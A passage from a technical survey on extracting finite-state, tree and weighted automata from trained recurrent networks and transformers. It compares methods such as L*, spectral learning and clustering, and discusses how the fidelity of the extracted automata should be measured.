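| D1: balanced brackets, no nesting | 0.996 | 0.996 | 3 of 3 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| D2: balanced brackets, up to two deep | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3 of 3 | 0.000 | 0.621 |
| Parity: an odd number of 1s | 0.458 | 0.496 | 2 of 3 | 0.471 | 0.517 |

With mixed training, the extraction found the correct machine in all three runs for five languages, taking at most 0.30 seconds each time. Because the extracted machine is the target for these languages, agreeing with it is the same as being correct, so the first two columns must match.

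The scores overstate the networks' accuracy because they cover only the end of each string. For D2 the accuracy is 1.000, but the networks made their first mistake after about 45 symbols on average. Most test strings had probably broken the bracket rules irreparably by the last ten positions, which would make the answer there easy.

Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method finds the correct automaton whenever the transformer has learned the language. The parity results show that it can also find the correct automaton when the transformer has not learned the language. The extraction returned the exact parity machine in two of three runs, but agreement at the end of the long strings averaged 0.496, about the same as guessing. The networks were right for about the first 17 symbols and then failed. The parity machine has only two states, so the search for counterexamples can run out of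 new combinations to explore after a few short strings, on which the network makes no mistakes. In the third run, the search found a disagreement, and L* kept adding states until time ran out. Extracting a small, familiar automaton therefore does not prove that the network follows the same rule on longer inputs.

### The missing dead state

Fidelity and accuracy can diverge widely, as they did for the networks trained only on accepted strings. For Ones, these networks scored 0.000 on the task, while the extracted machine matched the networks perfectly.

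The correct automaton for Ones has two states, one for strings of 1s and a dead state, which Adriaensen and Maene call a "garbage state", for strings that contain a 0. Their transformers learn from the label at every position, so each training string also provides training on all its prefixes. But no prefix of an accepted string can reach a dead state, because no continuation leads from there back to acceptance. The networks for Ones were trained only on accepted strings, so they had no examples containing a 0 and learned to accept every string. The extraction returned a single state that accepts everything, which describes the network exactly but is the wrong automaton for Ones.

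The machines for First and D1 were likewise the target automata without their dead states. The paper's table also lists the exact target for D1 in two of the three runs. This must be an error, since the target would have scored 0.000 against these networks, not 1.000. The two grid languages and parity have no dead state, and their results hardly changed. All three extractions for D2 timed out.

Language models also learn from text without examples labelled as wrong, so the same gap could affect studies that train them on formal languages. Many of these studies would not detect it, because they use a measure called sequence accuracy. After each prefix, the network predicts which symbols may come next and whether the string may end. The evaluation counts a string as accepted if the network predicted that each of its symbols, and its end, was possible.

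The string `())` is not in D1. After the first pair of brackets, a correct network predicts that only an opening bracket or the end can follow, so the evaluation rejects the string at the second closing bracket, whatever the network predicts afterwards. A network with no dead state might treat that extra bracket as if it were not there. It would then predict that the string may end, and so would accept `())` if asked to classify the whole string, but its sequence accuracy would still be perfect. In general, Adriaensen and Maene note, the grid automaton with n squares and suitable labels gets a perfect score on brackets nested up to n − 1 deep. Extracting the automaton reveals the difference, because the missing state affects its transitions.

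### Brackets, stacks and trees

A context-free grammar describes nesting with rules that replace one symbol with a sequence of symbols. For example, two rules generate all balanced strings with one kind of bracket: S may become (S)S or the empty string. A DFA can match such a grammar only up to a fixed nesting depth.

One way to extract a grammar from a network is to start with the DFAs that L* proposes for it. *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* identifies the pattern by which the whole series of DFAs grows and converts that pattern into a grammar. The grammar can then help classify deeply nested strings, on which the network becomes less accurate.

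Other methods learn the grammar directly but need to know which symbols open and close a level. *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (Muškardin and Burgstaller, 2025) explains that in a visibly pushdown language, each symbol of the alphabet always pushes something onto a stack, always pops something off, or always leaves the stack alone, so the input alone determines when the stack grows and shrinks. The paper's algorithm learns from a fixed set of labelled strings. *V-Star* (2024) instead uses queries to learn the formats of program inputs such as JSON and XML.

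Once the groups are known, each well-formed string can be turned into a tree. Here a is an opening bracket, b is a closing one, and □ is the empty string. An a becomes a node with two branches. The first holds whatever is inside the pair of brackets, and the second holds the matching b, with everything after the pair below it. A symbol that doesn't change the stack becomes a node with one branch, which holds the rest of the string. The string aabb, or (()), becomes a(a(□, b(□)), b(□)).

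A tree automaton reads such a tree from the leaves up and gives each node a state that depends on its symbol and the states directly below it. For balanced brackets, two states and a dead state are enough:

- □ gets the state S.
- b gets the state C if the node below it has S.
- a gets the state S if its first branch has S and its second has C.
- Everything else gets the dead state.

The automaton accepts if the top node has state S. Matching brackets can be any distance apart in the string but are always neighbours in the tree, so the same two states work at any depth.

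*Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (2021) combined this encoding with a version of L* for trees. The rows of the observation table are trees, and the columns are trees with a gap where a row's tree fits. To find counterexamples, the method searched the recurrent network's hidden states and tried random strings.

### Strings the grammar could not show

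da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, replaced that search with random trees and a PAC bound, so the method needs only "accept" or "reject" from the network and works on transformers. They also noticed that the method never tests some of the network's mistakes.

To answer a membership query about a tree, a program reads off its symbols from the top down and from left to right, and sends the string to the network. The learning algorithm also builds trees that do not encode any well-formed string. The standard method answers "reject" for all of these without consulting the network. Da Silva and Yovine's extended method consults it when the symbols spell an ill-formed string:

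| Tree | String | Standard method | Extended method |
|---|---|---|---|
| a(a(□, b(□)), b(□)) | aabb, correctly encoded | Network's verdict | Network's verdict |
| a(a(b(□), □), b(□)) | aabb, wrongly encoded | Reject | Reject |
| a(a(□, b(□)), □) | aab, ill-formed | Reject | Network's verdict |

Rejecting the second tree loses nothing, because the first already records whether the network accepts aabb. Rejecting the third can hide a mistake by the network. If the network accepts aab, the standard method does not detect this, and a grammar of this class could not express it anyway, because it can generate only well-formed strings. In effect, the method adds a dead state whether or not the network has one. For example, the standard method extracted a grammar for only the well-formed strings from an artificial target that accepts every string, just as it would from a target that accepts only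 the well-formed ones.

Da Silva and Yovine then tested both methods on a transformer from Molinolo De Ferrari's (2024) engineering thesis, *Exploring Attention Patterns and Neural Activations in Transformer Architectures for Sequence Classification*. The transformer has two layers and bidirectional attention. Trained to recognise balanced strings with one kind of bracket, it classified every training, validation and test string correctly.

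| | Standard method | Extended method |
|---|---|---|
| Membership queries | 136 | 13,594 |
| Queries that spelled ill-formed strings | 78 | 12,001 |
| Of these, accepted by the network | 33 | 9,535 |
| States of the tree automaton | 2 | 53 |

The standard method recovered the exact two-rule grammar for balanced brackets. The figures of 78 and 33 come from a monitor that sent the ill-formed strings to the network and recorded its answers, while the learning algorithm still received "reject". Someone with only the grammar would have concluded that the network had learned the language perfectly. The extended method found that the network accepted 9,535 ill-formed strings, 4,464 with too many closing brackets and 5,071 with too many opening ones. Its grammar matched the standard one on the sampled well-formed strings, so the mistakes appear only in the larger tree automaton.

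The monitor does not raise false alarms. On 15 artificial targets that were visibly pushdown languages, it recorded 24,228 ill-formed queries, none of which were accepted. On a target that also accepts balanced strings with one extra closing bracket in front, every ill-formed string it recorded as accepted had too many closing brackets.

The network accepted 9,535 of 12,001 ill-formed queries, but this 79% is not an estimate of its error rate. Da Silva and Yovine point out that the learning algorithm chooses which trees to query, depending on the counterexamples it has received. The extended method also adds accepted ill-formed trees to its table and builds further queries from them. Under the standard method, the same network accepted 42% of the ill-formed queries. The count is also of trees rather than strings, and different trees can spell the same string. For example, the string aab has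 five trees. Estimating the error rate would require ill-formed inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, independently of the learning algorithm. A single accepted ill-formed string still proves that the grammar does not describe the network on all inputs.

So many acceptances are surprising in a network with a perfect test score, since the incorrect strings in Molinolo De Ferrari's data were meant to be random sequences of brackets. Length may partly explain them, because the network was built for strings of up to 16 symbols and some queries may have been longer. A similar transformer in the thesis, trained on strings of up to 96 symbols, scored only about 75% on strings of 32 to 128.

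The test set may also have been less varied than it seems. The network has no positional encoding, so unless its output layer treats positions differently, it cannot distinguish () from )(. Such a network would fail a varied test, because about 18% of unbalanced strings of 16 brackets contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string generator printed in the thesis resets its random seed, which determines its choices, every time it runs. If the rest of the program never changed the seed, there was only one balanced and one unbalanced string for each length, and the network could have memorised them all.

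## Extraction from networks that output probabilities

Eyraud and Ayache (2021) point out in *Distillation of weighted automata from recurrent neural networks using a spectral approach* that recurrent networks in practical use are rarely trained to accept or reject strings. Most are language models, which give every symbol a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its symbols in turn and to its end, so the automaton to extract is weighted.

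### Vectors and matrices

A weighted automaton with n states has a start vector of n numbers, an n × n matrix for each symbol, and an end vector of n numbers. To find the weight of a string, one multiplies the start vector by the matrix of each symbol in turn, and the result by the end vector. Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *TAYSIR Competition*, which describes a contest in extracting simple models from trained networks, give an example with two states and the symbols a and b:

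- Start vector: I = [1, 0]
- End vector: F = [0, 1/4]
- Matrix for a: E_a = [[1/2, 1/6], [0, 1/4]]
- Matrix for b: E_b = [[0, 1/3], [1/4, 1/4]]

The number in row i and column j of a matrix is the weight of moving from state i to state j. In this example, all the weights are probabilities. From state 1, the machine produces an a and stays (1/2), produces an a and moves to state 2 (1/6), or produces a b and moves to state 2 (1/3). From state 2, it stops with probability 1/4 and otherwise produces another symbol.

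The weight of ab takes three multiplications:

1. [1, 0] times E_a is [1/2, 1/6].
2. [1/2, 1/6] times E_b is [1/24, 5/24].
3. [1/24, 5/24] times F is 5/96.

The machine therefore produces ab with probability 5/96, or about 5.2% of the time, which is the sum of the weights of two paths. In the first, the machine stays in state 1 on a and moves to state 2 on b, with weight 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 4/96. In the second, it moves to state 2 on a and stays there on b, with weight 1/6 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/96.

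Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2019) show in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* that weighted automata can express the same functions as second-order recurrent networks with linear activations. For each symbol it reads, such a network multiplies its hidden vector by a fixed matrix, as a weighted automaton does. The difficulty in extracting a weighted automaton from an ordinary network therefore comes from the network's nonlinear steps.

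### A state that never repeats

After any prefix, the state vector can be rescaled so that its entries add up to 1. They then give the probability of being in each state, given the symbols so far. (Shai and colleagues' transformers represented vectors of this kind.) Here is what happens in the example as the machine produces one a after another:

| Prefix | Rescaled state vector | Next is a | Next is b | String ends |
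|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | (1, 0) | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| a | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.563 | 0.375 | 0.063 |
| aa | (0.667, 0.333) | 0.528 | 0.389 | 0.083 |
| aaa | (0.632, 0.368) | 0.513 | 0.395 | 0.092 |
| Limit | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

After n a's, the ratio of the second entry to the first is 2/3 × (1 − 1/2^n). This ratio grows with n but never reaches 2/3, so the vector approaches (0.6, 0.4) but never equals it.

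A deterministic automaton has one set of next-symbol probabilities per state. The prefixes a, aa, aaa and so on all have different next-symbol probabilities, so an exact deterministic version of this two-state machine needs infinitely many states. But if small errors are acceptable, one state can represent all these prefixes. If that state assigns a, b and the end probabilities of 0.53, 0.3875 and 0.0825, no prediction is off by more than 0.033.

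### The Hankel matrix

The Hankel matrix of a function f on strings has a row for every prefix u and a column for every suffix v, with f(uv) as the entry where they meet. The observation table in L* is a finite piece of such a matrix whose entries are "accept" or "reject".

A DFA needs one state for each distinct row. A weighted automaton can have fewer, because its state vector can mix states. The rank of the matrix is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce every row. According to a theorem from the 1970s, a weighted automaton can compute f if and only if this rank is finite, and the smallest such automaton has exactly as many states as the rank.

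One half of the theorem, that an automaton with n states gives a matrix of rank at most n, is easy to prove. In such an automaton, f(uv) is the product of two vectors with n entries, the state vector after u and a vector that depends only on v. Every row is therefore a weighted sum of the same n rows. In the example, the rows for a, aa, aaa and so on are all different, but the rank is two.

### From queries to matrices

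The other half of the theorem can be turned into an extraction method, because its proof shows how to build the automaton from a finite block of the matrix. Eyraud and Ayache's spectral method has four steps:

1. Sample strings from the network, and collect their prefixes for the rows and their suffixes for the columns.
2. Query the network for the probability of every prefix followed by every suffix. This fills a table H. For each symbol, fill another table with that symbol inserted between prefix and suffix.
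3. Compute a singular value decomposition of H, which splits it into a sum of simple tables of rank one, ordered by size. Keep the r largest. The result can be written as a product LR, where L has r columns and R has r rows.
4. Read off the automaton. The matrix for a symbol is L⁺ times that symbol's table times R⁺, where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which does the job of an inverse for matrices that have none. The start vector is H's row for the empty prefix times R⁺, and the end vector is L⁺ times H's column for the empty suffix.

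The method needs no access to the network's hidden states or training data, so it works on any model that assigns numbers to strings. But it can require a lot of computation. With 3,000 prefixes, 3,000 suffixes and 20 symbols, the tables have 189 million entries.

For the two-state example, the empty string and a are enough as both prefixes and suffixes. H is then [[0, 1/24], [1/24, 1/32]]. Filling all three tables takes the probabilities of only eight strings: the empty string, a, b, aa, ab, ba, aaa and aba. With nothing to discard, one can set L = H and make R the identity matrix, which gives this automaton:

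- Start vector: [0, 1/24]
- End vector: [1, 0]
- Matrix for a: [[0, −1/8], [1, 3/4]]
- Matrix for b: [[−1/4, −1/48], [2, 1/2]]

It gives every string the same probability as the original, including 5/96 for ab.

### Why the weights are hard to read

These matrices contain negative numbers because updating the state vector involves a subtraction. In this version, the state vector after a prefix u is (f(u), f(ua)), and one of the update rules in the matrices is f(uaa) = 3/4 f(ua) − 1/8 f(u), which holds for every u. A weight of −1/8 cannot be the probability of moving to a state, and the paths through the automaton now partly cancel each other out, so a person can no longer learn anything by following a single path.

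The states are also arbitrary, because any invertible change of coordinates gives another automaton with the same number of states and the same output on every string. The singular value decomposition selects coordinates by the size of their singular values, so each state usually combines many columns of the table.

Rescaling helps only when there are no negative weights. Agarwal and Thakkar (2026), in *Localising Stochasticity in Weighted Automata*, prove that any automaton with non-negative weights and a finite total can be rescaled so that the weights at each state, including the weight for stopping, add up to 1. The method multiplies and divides the weights by each state's total over all possible continuations. In the automaton above, it also makes the weights at each state add up to 1, but one transition has a weight of 1.5 and stopping has a weight of −0.5. Sometimes no readable version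 exists, because, as Eyraud and Ayache note, weighted automata can express some distributions that no finite automaton with ordinary probabilities can.

Dropping singular values can also produce an automaton that assigns some strings a "probability" above 1. In the example, the singular values are about 0.060 and 0.029. Keeping only the larger one gives a one-state automaton in which each a multiplies the weight by 0.92 and each b by 1.18, so a string of 24 b's gets a weight above 1. Real extractions use larger tables and drop much smaller values, but the method never guarantees that its output is a probability distribution.

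Eyraud and Ayache concede that negative weights and nondeterminism make their automata less useful as explanations. But they argue that weighted automata have other advantages over networks, such as an efficient test of whether two automata are equivalent.

### How well the spectral method works

Eyraud and Ayache tested the method on networks with two recurrent layers of 400 units, trained on 62 problems. Of these, 48 came from randomly generated finite-state machines and 14 from the SPiCe benchmark, which includes text, software and biological data. The main measure was how often the automaton and the network disagreed about the most likely next symbol.

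On strings sampled from the networks, disagreement averaged 25.9% for the 48 artificial problems. When the prefixes and suffixes came from uniformly random strings instead, the average was 33.6%. On the SPiCe problems, disagreement ranged from 22% to 83% and averaged about 67%. The paper states that a majority of the scores are below 20%, but its detailed results show this for only 21 of the 62 problems. The scores are also the best over many table sizes and ranks, so someone who had to choose the settings in advance would probably do worse.

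The best automata averaged about 175 states. With 20 symbols, that means roughly 613,000 weights, compared with over two million parameters in the network's recurrent layers.

In most cases the singular values fell quickly to a long plateau of tiny values. Eyraud and Ayache conclude that the networks compute something close to a finite-state function, even when trained on natural data. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because long strings have tiny probabilities, so short strings dominate the table, and small singular values may still matter for predictions later in a string. When the automata for the artificial problems kept only the singular values that counted as significant, their rate of disagreement with the networks was on average 14 percentage points higher than that of the best automata from the same size of table, and 59 points higher in the worst case.

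The choice of prefixes and suffixes is another weak point, since the method does not check whether the table is large enough. In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud propose growing the table with counterexamples, as L* does. They would find these by comparing the automaton with a partition of the network's hidden states, but they have not yet implemented the idea.

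### A deterministic machine with a tolerance

*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts L* to produce a deterministic automaton with ordinary probabilities. Each entry in the observation table is the probability of the suffix's last symbol, given everything before it. The table doesn't use whole-string probabilities because they would shrink towards zero on long strings, making all long prefixes look alike.

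Two rows count as equal if their corresponding entries differ by at most a tolerance t. This lets the algorithm merge a, aa, aaa and so on in the example, but unlike equality in exact L*, matching within a tolerance isn't transitive. The probability that the next symbol is a is 0.563 after a, 0.513 after aaa, and 0.458 after bb. With t = 0.1, a matches aaa and aaa matches bb, but a does not match bb. Matching alone therefore doesn't divide the prefixes into groups. The algorithm first forms rough groups, then splits them until all the members of a group match each other and each symbol leads from a group to only one group.

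A small difference between two merged prefixes can also grow. In the example, the first table is complete with four prefixes (the empty one, a, b and bb), and the hypothesis merges ab with b because their predictions differ by at most 0.07. But after one more a, the probability that the next symbol is a is 0.359 for aba and 0.25 for ba. This is a difference of 0.109, so aba is a counterexample. Once aba is in the table, the algorithm adds a column that separates ab from b.

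Whenever the algorithm stops, the automaton is within the tolerance t of the network on every prefix in the table. For all other strings, the only evidence is a random test, which used 500 samples in the experiments. Errors within the tolerance multiply along a string. If the network gives each of ten symbols a probability of 0.5 and the automaton gives 0.4, the automaton's probability for the whole string is about a ninth of the network's.

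Weiss and colleagues compared their method with n-grams and with an earlier version of the spectral method, which Ayache and Eyraud, in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, had developed with a colleague. The networks were two-layer LSTMs. The table shows how often each model disagreed with its network about the most likely next symbol, with the model's size in brackets:

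| Training data | Tolerance method (states) | Spectral method (states) | n-gram (table entries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPiCe 1, synthetic | 9.3% (152) | 31.9% (12) | 33.7% (8,421) |
| SPiCe 2, synthetic | 8.0% (962) | 26.3% (7) | 27.8% (1,111) |
| SPiCe 4, text | 30.1% (4,999) | 45.3% (450) | 9.9% (186,601) |
| SPiCe 6, software | 59.3% (5,000) | 70.5% (17) | 28.5% (127,817) |
| SPiCe 10, biology | 65.1% (4,987) | 84.5% (42) | 34.8% (153,688) |
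| Cycle of nine states | 0% (9) | 0% (80) | 12.9% (63) |
| Cycle of five states | 0% (5) | 0.2% (49) | 12.0% (3,859) |
| Parity of 0s and of 1s | 0% (4) | 0% (44) | 18.9% (63) |

In the last three rows, the next symbol can depend on symbols arbitrarily far back, so no n-gram can capture the dependence. The tolerance method recovered exactly the right states and transitions. The spectral automata predicted almost as well but had about ten times as many states, so the original machine is not recognizable in them.

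On text, software and biological data, n-grams were clearly better than both methods, and their size doesn't explain this. For the text problem, the n-gram has 186,601 entries. The tolerance method's automaton stores about 170,000 numbers (4,999 states with 34 probabilities each, one for each of 33 symbols and one for stopping), and the 450-state spectral automaton has over 6.6 million weights. The n-gram was wrong a third as often as the tolerance method. It had the advantage of five million sampled strings, while the tolerance method stopped at 5,000 prefixes before any hypothesis passed its test. Still, recent symbols probably determine most of what these networks predict, and an n-gram uses all its entries for recent symbols.

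The tolerance can make a large difference. For SPiCe 1, with t = 0.1, the algorithm accepted a single-state automaton that disagreed with the network 37.6% of the time. The result in the table used t = 0.05. Weiss and colleagues suggest starting with a large tolerance and reducing it if the algorithm accepts a hypothesis too soon.

Scores from different papers are not directly comparable, even for the same method. On SPiCe 4, the spectral method had 45% disagreement in this study and 59% in Eyraud and Ayache's, which used different networks and settings.

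### Clusters for words

Both methods require a lot of computation when the vocabulary has thousands of words. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) returns to clustering. The networks are text classifiers that give a probability for each label after every word. K-means groups these outputs, and each cluster becomes a state. For each word, the extraction counts how often the network moves from one cluster to another and turns the counts into a matrix of probabilities. All the weights are non-negative, and each state has a clear meaning, such as "probably sports news".

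The main obstacle is that most words are rare. One of their datasets, a collection of news titles, has 205,927 words in total and a vocabulary of 20,317, about half of which appears at most twice. With 40 states, the matrices have 812,680 rows, so even if every word in the dataset filled a different row, about three quarters of the rows would stay empty.

Wei and colleagues fill an empty row by putting part of the weight on staying in the current state and dividing the rest according to where the same word leads from other states, with similar states counting more. Suppose a word has never occurred in state 3. From state 1, it has led to state 1 once and to state 2 three times, and from state 2, it has led to each of them once. If state 1 counts twice as much as state 2, the combined counts are 3 for state 1 and 7 for state 2. With half the weight on staying in state 3, the row for state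 3 becomes 0.15, 0.35 and 0.5.

They also add a fixed chance of staying in the current state to every row, and run the network on altered sentences with some words replaced by synonyms or by a marker for unknown words. The table shows how often the automaton and the network chose the same label, and how far apart their label probabilities were by a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence, for which lower is better:

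| Method | News: same label | News: divergence | Toxic comments: same label | Toxic comments: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rows set to zero | 26% | 0.25 | 57% | 0.09 |
| Empty rows set to equal probabilities | 60% | 0.21 | 86% | 0.06 |
| Empty rows filled from similar states | 80% | 0.10 | 91% | 0.02 |
| The same, with a chance of staying | 82% | 0.13 | 92% | 0.03 |
| The same, with altered sentences | 84% | 0.12 | 94% | 0.02 |

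Most of the improvement comes from filling the empty rows, so much of the automaton consists of educated guesses about transitions nobody observed. The chance of staying makes the automaton's labels match the network's more often but makes its probabilities match less closely, so the best setting depends on whether labels or probabilities matter more.

This method also has a limit that more data wouldn't remove. It puts two prefixes in the same state whenever the network currently gives them similar label probabilities, even if the network has stored different information about them. For example, the word "not" may hardly change the current prediction but reverse the effect of the next word. The method cannot represent this with a chance of staying in the current state that is the same for every word.

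In *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) cluster the hidden states instead, which keeps more of the network's memory. They represent each sentence as the sequence of clusters its hidden states fall into, build a prefix tree from these sequences, and merge nodes with similar futures. On real text, the average fidelity was over 90%, compared with under 60% for an earlier method that extracted DFAs. But the resulting automaton reads clusters, not words, so it can process a new sentence only after the network has run on it. Its fidelity is therefore not comparable with that of an automaton that reads words directly.

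### From a one-layer transformer to a weighted automaton

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning a one-layer transformer into a recurrent network, then applying the spectral method to that network. The work is theoretical and includes no experiments.

In the transformer, each token (a word or part of a word) has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The output at the last position is a weighted average of all the values so far, where each value's weight grows exponentially with the match between its key and the last token's query. The recurrent version reads the tokens one by one and stores the logarithm of the total weight and the average of the values so far. Each new token moves the average towards its own value in proportion to its share of the total weight.

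The printed construction contains a mistake. The proof treats the stored average as an unnormalised sum, and the output step divides it by the total weight again. For two tokens with weights of 1 and values 1 and 3, the stored average is correctly 2, but the final division turns it into 1. Removing that division fixes the mistake.

A more serious flaw is that every update uses the last token's query, which is not available when a recurrent network reads the first token. The construction therefore shows how to compute attention in a single pass once the last token is known, but it does not meet the paper's definition of a recurrent network, which requires a fixed start and a fixed update rule. One repair is to keep a separate average for every token that might come last. This works because the model has no position information, so a token's three vectors are always the same. With a vocabulary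 of 50,000 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, the hidden state would have about 38 million numbers.

The spectral step doesn't need the recurrent network, because it only uses outputs, which a program can get directly from the transformer. It does need a Hankel matrix of low rank, and even very simple attention can produce one of infinite rank. Suppose all the attention weights are equal, and the value is 1 for a and 0 for every other token. The output is then the share of a's in the string. For i a's followed by j b's, this is i/(i + j), and every square block of these numbers has full rank. By the Hankel theorem, no weighted automaton computes this function exactly on all strings, though one can approximate it or match it up to some length.

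Agarwal and colleagues limit the length of prefixes and suffixes to θ tokens and use every string within that limit as both. The table therefore has about |Σ|^(2θ) entries, where |Σ| is the number of tokens. For 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, that is 6.25 × 10^18 entries, or 25 exabytes at four bytes each, and the method needs another table of the same size for every token. They acknowledge that this exponential growth is the main barrier. Sampling the prefixes and suffixes, as Eyraud and Ayache do, would avoid this growth but give up the paper's guarantee for all short strings.

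### Testing whether a model matches an automaton

The same paper proposes an identity test, which uses random samples to check whether a model's distribution over strings is close to that of a known weighted automaton. Distance here is the sum of the differences in probability over all strings. The test sets a length limit that the automaton's strings rarely exceed, and rejects the model if too many of the model's samples are longer. Otherwise, it applies an existing statistical test to the strings within the limit, of which there are finitely many.

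According to the paper, with high probability the test accepts if the distance is below ε and rejects if it is above ε. No test can do this with a fixed number of samples, because distances just below and just above ε are practically indistinguishable. The statistical test for short strings has guarantees only for distances below ε/3 or above ε, but the proof also relies on its answers for distances in between.

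The formula for the length is also wrong. It uses powers of 1 − ρ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the sum of the symbol matrices, but the probability of long strings shrinks with powers of ρ. For the two-state example, ρ is about 0.854. The formula gives six as the length that leaves at most 1% of the probability on longer strings, but 39.8% of the probability lies on strings longer than that. The correct length is about 30.

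With that correction, the test is still possible in principle but needs a very large number of samples. There are over two billion strings of up to 30 symbols over a and b, and by the paper's estimate the number of samples grows almost in proportion to the number of strings. Testing a model against this two-state automaton with ε = 0.03 would take on the order of a hundred million samples.

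## Measuring fidelity against size

A report on an extracted automaton should include at least its fidelity to the network and its number of states. Counting the states is easy, but judging fidelity is harder because it depends on the test strings, how often the network outputs each label, and the score of a baseline model built without information about the network.

### Agreement without copying

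Fidelity measures agreement with the network rather than with the correct labels, but two models can agree often without either having copied the other. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) study distillation, which trains one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). They imagine three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. The second agrees with the third more often than the first does because it is more accurate, not because it is a better copy.

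To address this, they train a second student as a control, in the same way but from a different teacher, and compare it with the first teacher. If the second student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does, both agree with that teacher because they are good at the task. The equivalent control for extraction is to compare the automaton with a second network trained on the same data.

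Accuracy is a poor measure of fidelity, even when the student could copy the teacher exactly. Stanton and colleagues got over 99% agreement between two small, identical image networks, but much lower agreement between two larger ones. With little training data, the larger student was more accurate than its teacher, and it lost accuracy as more data brought it closer to the teacher. Agreement also stayed below 100% throughout the experiments in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025). *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance.

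### A rare class

Take an alphabet of 64 letters and a network that accepts a string if it contains aa. The exact DFA has three states. About 1% of random strings of 43 letters contain aa, so a one-state DFA that rejects everything does very well on 10,000 of them:

| | DFA accepts | DFA rejects | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network accepts | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Network rejects | 0 | 9,900 | 100% |
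| All strings | 0 | 10,000 | 99% |

The DFA is wrong about every string the network accepts. This becomes visible when agreement is reported separately for accepted and rejected strings, or when the test set contains equal numbers of each, where agreement is only 50%. A report can also state how much better the automaton does than a constant answer. If always rejecting is wrong on 1% of strings and an automaton is wrong on 0.2%, the automaton makes 80% fewer errors.

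To draw more strings from the rare class, one can make all accepted strings of a given length equally likely, as van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2023) do in *MLRegTest*, a benchmark of 1,800 regular languages. They point out that building strings letter by letter, choosing at random among the letters that still allow aa to appear, would put aa at the very end of most strings, because the rule forces aa only there. A DFA that checked only the last two letters would then look almost perfect.

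Accuracy on the benchmark also depends heavily on the choice of test strings. The benchmark's "adversarial" test sets consist of pairs of strings that differ by a single edit, one in the language and one outside it. Networks averaged 94.4% accuracy on short random strings, 88.8% on longer random ones, 78.1% on short adversarial ones and 73.4% on long adversarial ones. These scores measure accuracy on the task, but the same design would suit fidelity. The test would use pairs a single edit apart that the network classifies differently, and check whether the automaton classifies them differently too.

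There are also few short strings. *Tensorized Automata* (2026) checks agreement on all words of up to six symbols, of which there are only 127 over a two-symbol alphabet, and tests separately for equivalence with the minimal DFA.

### Scoring probabilities

For networks that output probabilities, the simplest measure is how often the automaton picks the same most likely symbol. Stanton and colleagues also use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares all the probabilities. If the network gives symbol x the probability p(x) and the automaton gives it q(x), the divergence is the sum over all symbols of

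p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are the same. Suppose the network gives two symbols probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the automaton gives them 0.6 and 0.4. They agree on which symbol is more likely, but the divergence is 0.226. If the network instead gives 0.51 and 0.49, and the automaton gives 0.49 and 0.51, they disagree on which symbol is more likely, but the divergence is only 0.0008.

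KL divergence has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the automaton rules out a symbol to which the network assigns nonzero probability. A value like 0.36 is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. In X's experiments on small transformers, the transitions between clusters had a divergence of 0.360 from the true transitions when the symbols gave little evidence of the hidden state. Random state labels scored 0.359, so the clusters recovered the transitions no better than chance.

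Squared error has the opposite weakness when the numbers are probabilities of whole strings. If the network gives a string a probability of 10^−9 and the automaton gives 10^−6, the automaton is off by a factor of 1,000, yet the squared error is about 10^−12.

### A curve instead of a point

Simpler extracted models are usually less faithful to the network. *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019), a doctoral thesis on if-then rules, uses an extraction algorithm with an adjustable penalty for complexity. Lowering the penalty gives longer, more accurate rule sets. For most of the deep networks in the thesis, only the final layer had rules that were both simple and accurate.

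L* produces a series of increasingly large hypothesis automata without extra work. Most studies publish only the final one, but publishing the error and number of states for several would show whether adding states reduces the error enough to justify a larger automaton.

### The TAYSIR competition

The TAYSIR contest ran in March and April 2023. Eyraud and colleagues trained over 10,000 networks and selected 21 for the ranking, split into a track of 11 that accept or reject strings and a track of 10 language models. Most were recurrent, and each track included one transformer. Participants received the networks and some validation strings, and could submit any kind of model. More than 40 teams registered, but only seven submitted models, over 700 in total.

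Lower scores were better. Half of the score was the model's error, measured against the network's outputs even where the organizers knew the correct answers. A quarter was the model's memory use relative to the network's, and the last quarter was its running time.

Muškardin and colleagues, the overall winners, used query learning with strong tests. In *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition*, Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023) also used query learning, with random strings as tests. The table gives their results on the classification tasks. Tasks 1.1 to 1.7 use regular languages from MLRegTest, 1.8 and 1.11 use protein sequences labeled as enzymes or non-enzymes, and 1.9 and 1.10 use strings from context-free grammars.

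| Task | Network's accuracy | Error of best constant answer | Muškardin and colleagues: states | Error | Mayr and colleagues: states | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
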